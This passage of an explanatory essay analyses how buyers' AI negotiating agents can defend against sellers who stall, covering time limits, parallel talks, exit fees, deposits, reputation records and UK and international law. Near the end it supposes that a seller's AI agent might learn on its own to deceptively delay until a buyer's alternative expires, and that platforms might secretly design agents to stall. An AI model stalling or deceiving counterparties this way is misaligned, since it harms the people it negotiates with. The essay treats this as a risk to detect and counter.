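A budget for the whole purchase works without identifying anyone, but a staller can use up time that honest sellers need. In the earlier example with a 9.4-hour budget, one full session with a staller leaves 2.4 hours, which cuts the next honest seller's chance of agreeing from 75 to 38 per cent. A dealer who only wants to keep the buyer away from his competitors has then partly succeeded, even though the buyer may still have her £400 offer.

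Splitting the time budget into three equal sessions would stop one staller from taking most of it. Each seller would get just over three hours, which is too little for honest sellers who make their real concessions late.

### Short, long or no limit?

The best choice depends heavily on how common stallers are. The table shows the buyer's average saving for different shares of stalling sellers, with all other assumptions unchanged. Taking the second offer immediately would save her £400.

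| Sellers who stall | 3-hour limit | 7-hour limit | 24-hour limit | No limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | £441 | £464 | £476 | £475 |
| 5% | £437 | £457 | £462 | £456 |
| 20% | £423 | £429 | £408 | £384 |
| 40% | £403 | £392 | £336 | £288 |

If 1 per cent of sellers stall, a seven-hour limit costs the buyer £11 compared with no limit, because it mostly cuts off honest sellers. If 5 per cent stall, a seven-hour limit and no limit give about the same result, and a longer limit is better than either. If 40 per cent stall, even the best limit is barely better than taking the second offer at once.

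The buyer doesn't need a time limit to protect her alternative if she has none, if it can't disappear, or if her agent can accept it while the talks continue. She may still want a limit to reduce computing costs and the attention she gives to the talks.

In Damiano and colleagues' model, extending a deadline helps if the parties would otherwise end in deadlock, because it gives them more time to concede early on, but it hurts if they would have conceded at the last moment anyway. The best deadline is immediate when the parties' interests conflict very little or very strongly. When the conflict is moderate, the deadline should be just long enough for a party with a poor option to give way by the end. The model doesn't allow side payments, so it fits a committee choosing a standard better than two people haggling over a car.

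People who set deadlines for others tend to make them too short. *Ultimatum Deadlines* reports an experiment in which one person made an offer and decided how long the other had to accept it. Under the paper's theory, a proposer who is unsure of the other person's situation should allow more time, unless the uncertainty is very large.

Whether the car buyer is safer setting the limit too long or too short depends on how many sellers stall. If 5 per cent do, a 24-hour limit saves her £25 more than a 3-hour one, but if 20 per cent do, the 3-hour limit saves her £15 more.

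## What else can keep the alternatives open?

A time limit shortens an exclusive session, but the buyer's agent could often avoid exclusivity by talking to several sellers at once before committing to one. The first seller's excuses would then delay only his own sale.

### Talking to several sellers at once

In parallel negotiation, the second seller's £400 offer still has about a 5 per cent chance of disappearing each hour that the buyer's agent holds out for the £600 deal. But the agent can hear that the offer is about to go, and accept it. If the second seller gives such a warning half the time, the average loss from a seven-hour wait falls from £118 to £59.

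Talking to more sellers also reduces the need for long waits. Under the earlier assumptions, a single seller has a 60 per cent chance of agreeing within seven hours, while three independent sellers approached at once have a 74 per cent chance of producing at least one deal within three. If the agent talks to all the sellers at once, a dealer who controls ten of them also gains nothing by sending them one after another.

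How many sellers should an agent contact? Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, studied a platform that has sold a product to a customer and must quickly buy it from one of several suppliers. It has time for one round of negotiations, and chooses how many suppliers to approach and the highest price it will pay. Its expected profit has four parts:

- the profit if at least one supplier accepts
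- minus the loss if none does
- minus a cost for each negotiation
- minus a cost for each acceptance after the first, since the platform needs only one

An extra supplier helps only if all the others refuse, so each one adds less than the last. In one example with 20 suppliers, the best plan is to offer 13 of them a price that each has a 16 per cent chance of accepting. At least one accepts about 90 per cent of the time. With more suppliers to approach, the platform can also offer each a lower price.

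Across 1,944 combinations of market conditions, negotiating with one supplier captured 61.4 per cent of the gain available from the best plan, and contacting all the suppliers captured 85.7 per cent. These results come from a mathematical model and did not involve AI agents negotiating.

The model does not include stallers, but they would behave like suppliers who never accept. If a fifth of the suppliers in the 20-supplier example were stallers, approaching 16 or 17 instead of 13 would restore the 90 per cent chance of success at the same price. Each staller would then waste one of the platform's conversations instead of the whole negotiating period.

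This works much less well if the suppliers tend to refuse together. When Xu and Zhu made suppliers' prices strongly correlated, a plan that assumed independence earned a profit of 0.042 instead of 0.519, where 1 is the average supplier's minimum price. Approaching four suppliers instead of 14, and offering each a better price, raised the profit to 0.169. Ten sellers who belong to the same dealer would be an extreme case of such correlation.

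### Choosing among the answers

An agent with several conversations also has to compare them. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 160 simulated purchases and rentals, scoring each deal out of 100 for how much it benefited both sides. The average score fell from 36.4 with one buyer and one seller to 30.7 with multiple buyers or sellers. The decline was 11.5 points for InternVL3-38B, a small open model, but only 1.6 for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models may cope well with extra counterparts, though their scores were low even in one-to-one negotiations.

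Bansal and colleagues found that many agents also take the first acceptable proposal, which wastes most of the benefit of asking several sellers. Software can prevent this by controlling when the agent may commit. MACH Alliance's *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a retailer's agent buys 100 tents. The agent negotiates with three suppliers at once and accepts no offer until all three have given a final answer; otherwise, the fastest supplier would win. In the standard run, it compares final prices of $91.68 and $92.24 per tent and takes the lower one.

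This rule would be dangerous without a deadline, because one supplier that never gave a final answer could hold up the other two. The demonstration allows negotiations to time out, but none of its suppliers was designed to stall. It illustrates how a parallel system can work, but it doesn't test how well one resists an attack.

The agent also quotes one supplier's price to another while there is still time to bargain. In an early version with no competitive supplier, it paid its $94 maximum in 3 of 20 runs. Negotiating with a second seller can therefore improve the price as well as protect against delay.

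### Money that can be promised only once

Parallel conversations don't help the buyer much if her agent can make only one binding offer at a time. Suppose she can afford only one car. If her agent sends binding offers to three sellers and two accept, she has bought a car she can't pay for. If it sends one offer at a time, each seller can keep her money tied up until the offer to him expires.

Schillo, Fischer and Kray (2001), in *The eager bidder problem*, describe the same difficulty for agents that bid for several tasks at once. An agent that reserves its resources too early may turn down other work and then lose the bid, but if it waits too long to reserve them, it may win more tasks than it can perform. They compare several solutions and conclude that none is best in every setting.

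Whether to make offers all at once or in turn depends on how likely they are to succeed. If each of three sellers has an independent 20 per cent chance of accepting an offer within an hour, making all three offers at once gives the buyer a 49 per cent chance of at least one deal in that hour and a 10 per cent chance of two or more. Making the offers in turn avoids duplicates but can take three hours.

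Duplicates are much more common when an agent approaches many sellers. In the example where the best plan is to approach 13 suppliers, an average of 1.2 more suppliers accept than the platform needs. The plan is still worthwhile because cancelling a surplus deal costs only 5 per cent of the average supplier's minimum price. If cancelling a car purchase means losing a £500 deposit, the agent should send far fewer binding offers.

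One solution is to keep the early talks non-binding. In *New Mechanism for Multiagent Extensible Negotiations*, Aknine (2014) proposes a protocol that lets travel agencies and their suppliers first explore options without commitment. Once an agency shows that it wants a proposal, the supplier commits to it for a stated period, during which the agency can still withdraw without penalty.

This keeps the buyer's alternatives open but harms the sellers. An agent that collected 24-hour offers from ten car sellers would leave nine of them waiting for nothing. Xu and Zhu recommend limiting how often agents contact sellers and counting the sellers' attention as a cost. Short offers would also help, since a seller loses much less by holding a car for an hour than for a day.

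### Paying to leave a deal

The buyer's agent could accept the second offer under a contract that lets her cancel for a fee, and keep talking to the first seller. Sandholm and Lesser proposed such contracts for software agents in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (2001). Either side can cancel at any time by paying the other a penalty they agreed on in advance. Raising the penalty gives them less freedom to cancel, until the deal is nearly as firm as an ordinary contract.

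Suppose the second seller agrees to a £50 exit fee for the buyer. If the first seller later offers the £600 saving, she pays the fee and still saves £550, which is £150 better than staying. In general, leaving is worthwhile if

new saving − exit fee > current saving

Here, the first seller has to offer more than £450. If he never offers anything, she still has the second car.

If the first seller has seven hours to agree, the contract with the second seller saves the buyer £490 on average, compared with £429 for an exclusive session of the same length. If she can keep looking for 24 hours, her average saving rises to £519. The second seller might reasonably want a fee of more than £50, because he has a 79 per cent chance of losing the sale in that time. Even with a £120 fee, she would save £463 on average, so they have some room to agree on a fee. If the fee is £200, the right to leave for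 the £600 deal is worth nothing to her.

These figures assume that the second seller keeps to the deal. If he can also leave for £50, another buyer who offers him £100 more could take the car. His exit fee has to be high enough to prevent this, or at least to compensate the first buyer for losing her alternative.

When both sides can leave, each may wait for the other to go first. Sandholm and Lesser give an example in which a customer hires a contractor for 52.5. The customer can cancel for 30 and the contractor for 20. Each may later receive a better outside offer, and the contractor has to decide first. Ignoring the customer's choice, the contractor should leave for any job that pays more than 72.5. But there is a 22.5 per cent chance that the customer will cancel and pay the contractor 30. Taking this into account, the contractor should wait unless the other job pays more than

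52.5 + (20 + 0.225 × 30)/(1 − 0.225) = 87

If the other job pays 80, the contractor would be better off paying to leave the deal, but it stays in the hope that the customer will pay to leave instead. The contract still benefits both sides on average. In this example, they couldn't have agreed on any fully binding price, because the customer expected to find the service elsewhere for 50 and the contractor expected to earn 55 elsewhere.

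High exit fees can trap the person they are meant to protect. Nguyen and Jennings, in *Reasoning about commitments in multiple concurrent negotiations*, simulated a buyer's agent that negotiates with up to 30 sellers and can hold a provisional deal while it looks for a better one. The fee for leaving a deal is a percentage of the deal's value, and can rise as the deadline approaches. When sellers always left for a better offer, the buyer ended with a deal 97 per cent of the time with a 5 per cent fee, but only 84 per cent of the time with a 100 per cent fee. The average value of its deals also fell, from 0.61 to 0.46 on a scale where 1 is the best possible.

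The high fee kept the buyer in its first deal. If the seller then left, the buyer might not have time to find another. However, the simulated sellers left as often under high fees as under low ones, and real sellers would probably leave less often when fees were high. An agent that accepted only fairly good provisional deals did better than one that accepted any deal.

The two sides can also negotiate the fee. In An and Lesser's simulations (*Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty*, 2011), this produced a higher total benefit than a fixed fee or a percentage of the price. But a staller could use the extra term to cause more delay, so the buyer's agent should probably start with a standard fee and make the other side justify any change.

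### Charging for delay

Some sellers will refuse to negotiate unless the buyer stops talking to everyone else. They may have a good reason, such as the cost of an inspection. The buyer's agent can ask the seller to pay the buyer for the risk she takes. Under the loss formula, seven hours of exclusive negotiation cost her £118 on average, so she could agree to them for that amount.

A smaller payment might be enough to deter a staller. The blocker in the earlier example gains £9 an hour, so any charge above that makes stalling unprofitable. The seller could pay a £63 deposit before a seven-hour session and get it back if they reach a deal. An honest seller has a 25 per cent chance of failing to agree in time, so the deposit costs him about £16 on average, while the blocker always loses the full £63.

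The honest seller may add that £16 to his price or decide not to negotiate. A private seller who needs the money may not be able to put up £63, while a dealer would barely notice it. The charge could exclude some of the honest sellers the buyer hopes to find, and it wouldn't stop a saboteur who is willing to lose money.

The buyer shouldn't keep the whole deposit if she can cause the talks to fail. Otherwise she could demand exclusivity deposits from several sellers, reject every offer and make money from the delay. A marketplace could hold the deposits and give unclaimed ones to charity, but then the buyer wouldn't be compensated for losing an alternative. It could instead return the deposit to any seller who makes a reasonable binding offer, though somebody would have to decide what counts as reasonable.

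Charging everyone for time would also discourage parallel negotiation. At £9 an hour, thirteen seven-hour sessions would cost the buyer £819, more than the £600 she hopes to save. Charging only sellers who demand exclusivity avoids this problem. As with premiums in blockchain swaps, the fee needs to reflect what the buyer gives up by waiting.

### Keeping a record

A marketplace can learn more about a seller than one buyer can, because it observes many of the seller's sessions. Under the earlier assumptions, a seller who fails to reach an agreement within seven hours is still about 50 per cent likely to be honest. After three such sessions in a row, the chance falls to about 6 per cent.

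This assumes that the failures are independent and that a bad record follows the seller. A staller who can open a new account after every third session will always look like a newcomer. The marketplace could distrust all new accounts, but that would punish people selling their first car. It could check identities or charge for accounts, though charging has the same drawbacks as a deposit. In the MACH Alliance demonstration, a fourth supplier advertises the best prices, but the buyer's agent never contacts it because its credentials fail the checks.

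A rival could also give an honest seller a staller's history by sending three buyers' agents to him and having them reject all his offers. Reviews would be even easier to manipulate, because the rival wouldn't need to negotiate. The marketplace should therefore rely on records of times and binding offers rather than on buyers' suspicions.

Even an accurate success rate would not reveal the opportunist, who always reaches a deal, but only after the buyer's alternative has gone. To detect this, the marketplace would need to know when rival offers expired, or at least notice that the seller's first binding offer always comes very late. But a database of buyers' alternatives would be extremely valuable to dishonest sellers, so building one creates a new risk.

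### When the law treats stalling as bad faith

The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, a set of model rules from an intergovernmental institute in Rome, address this kind of conduct. Under article 2.1.15, people are free to negotiate and aren't liable just because they fail to agree. But someone who negotiates in bad faith must compensate the other side for the resulting losses. The article's example of bad faith is starting or continuing talks with no intention of reaching an agreement.

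The official commentary illustrates the rule with a restaurant owner who wants to sell. A false buyer keeps the owner talking so that a competitor can't buy the restaurant, then leaves once the competitor has bought another one. The owner later sells for less than the competitor would have paid, and can recover the difference from the false buyer.

To win, the victim has to prove that the other side acted in bad faith and that this caused the loss. The victim can recover the cost of the negotiations and the value of a lost alternative, but generally not the profit from the deal that never happened. If this rule covered the car buyer, she could claim the £400 saving she lost, but not the £600 she was promised. She would have to show that the second seller would have sold to her and that she would have accepted.

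The rule is less clear about the opportunist, who intends to reach an agreement, but only after the alternative has gone. The article gives a lack of intention to reach an agreement as one example of bad faith, so a tribunal could find that deliberately destroying the alternative is another. A seller who merely waits for a better price would have a much stronger defence.

The Principles don't apply automatically. Businesses can choose them in a contract, and arbitrators sometimes use them, but they aren't meant for ordinary consumer purchases. Some national laws are similar. Article 1112 of the French Civil Code requires people to negotiate in good faith, and also excludes compensation for the benefits expected from a contract that was never made.

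### Why English law is different

English law has no general duty to negotiate in good faith. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the owners of a photographic processing business promised prospective buyers that they would stop dealing with anyone else, then sold to a third party. The House of Lords refused to enforce a duty to keep negotiating in good faith, which it considered too uncertain and incompatible with each side's freedom to pursue its own interests. It also refused to enforce the promise not to deal with others, because the promise had no end date. The buyers kept £700 in damages for misrepresentation, which covered their wasted costs.

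A promise of exclusivity for a fixed time can be binding. In *Pitt v PHH Asset Management* (1993), a seller agreed to consider no other offers for a house if Pitt exchanged contracts within two weeks of receiving the draft. The seller then sold to a rival bidder for more. The Court of Appeal enforced the promise because it had a fixed time limit and Pitt had given something in return, including his own promise to move quickly.

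If the car buyer pays the second seller £10 to keep his offer open for 20 hours, she can enforce that promise. If he gets nothing in return, he can usually withdraw the offer early, even if he said it would stay open. But if her agent gives the first seller a fixed period of exclusivity in return for something, he may be able to enforce that promise too, and he would have no duty to use the time to negotiate seriously. Her agent should therefore promise exclusivity only for a short time, and only if the seller makes a binding offer or pays for it.

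The buyer might still have a claim for deceit if the first seller lied. She would have to prove that he knowingly or recklessly made a false statement, that he meant her to rely on it, and that relying on it caused her a loss. Saying "I want to sell you this car" can count as a false statement if he doesn't, because English courts treat a person's present intention as a fact. In *4 Eng v Harper* (2008), the High Court allowed the victim of a fraudulent sale to recover for the lost chance to buy a different company. A car buyer could make a similar argument about her £400 offer. A careful staller could avoid such a claim by asking questions and never saying that he wants to sell.

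### Proving what software intended

The buyer's claim can still succeed if the seller's lie reached only her agent and no person read it. In *Renault UK v FleetPro* (2007), the High Court accepted that someone can commit deceit by giving false information to a machine that processes it for the victim.

Intent may be harder to prove when software wrote the lie. No court seems to have decided a case about an AI agent accused of stalling, so the best guidance comes from other disputes. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a cryptocurrency case, one party's trades were made by a program. To decide what that party had known, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at the programmer's knowledge, because the program always followed its instructions in the same way. Language models are less predictable. A seller's agent, told only to maximise profit, might discover by itself that delay works.

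The person using the agent may still be responsible for what it writes. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's inaccurate advice and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the case was about negligence, and proving deceit requires more than carelessness.

The seller's records could provide better evidence of stalling than the conversation. Very strong evidence would include an instruction to keep the buyer busy until Friday, or a record showing that the seller had no car or that his agent had no authority to accept any price. The agent's conversations with other buyers might also show that it regularly waited until their alternatives expired. In the MACH Alliance demonstration, each company keeps a signed record of its side of every negotiation, including those that end without a deal. Such a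 record would show what each side wrote and when, but not the reasons for any delay.

An expert could also run the seller's agent many times, sometimes telling it that a rival offer expires on Friday and sometimes not. If it made a serious offer on Saturday only in the runs where it was told about the deadline, that would be good evidence that the agent was exploiting the deadline, but weaker evidence that the seller knew. The expert would need the same version of the model and the same instructions, which the seller may not have kept.

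Someone other than the seller may also have shaped the agent's behaviour. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms or advertisers whose interests an agent serves without its user's knowledge. If a platform earned money for every hour buyers spent in a conversation, it might design sellers' agents to delay. The car seller could then be honest, and the buyer would have to find evidence of what the platform intended.

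Few people would go to court over a £400 loss, especially if they have to prove someone else's intention. A regulator is better placed to act if a business stalls thousands of customers. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has allowed Britain's Competition and Markets Authority to fine businesses up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover for unfair practices towards consumers, without first going to court. The Act doesn't mention stalling, but it covers misleading conduct likely to change a consumer's decision about a purchase. That could include a dealer whose agents pretend to be ready to sell, but not a private individual who does the same with one car.
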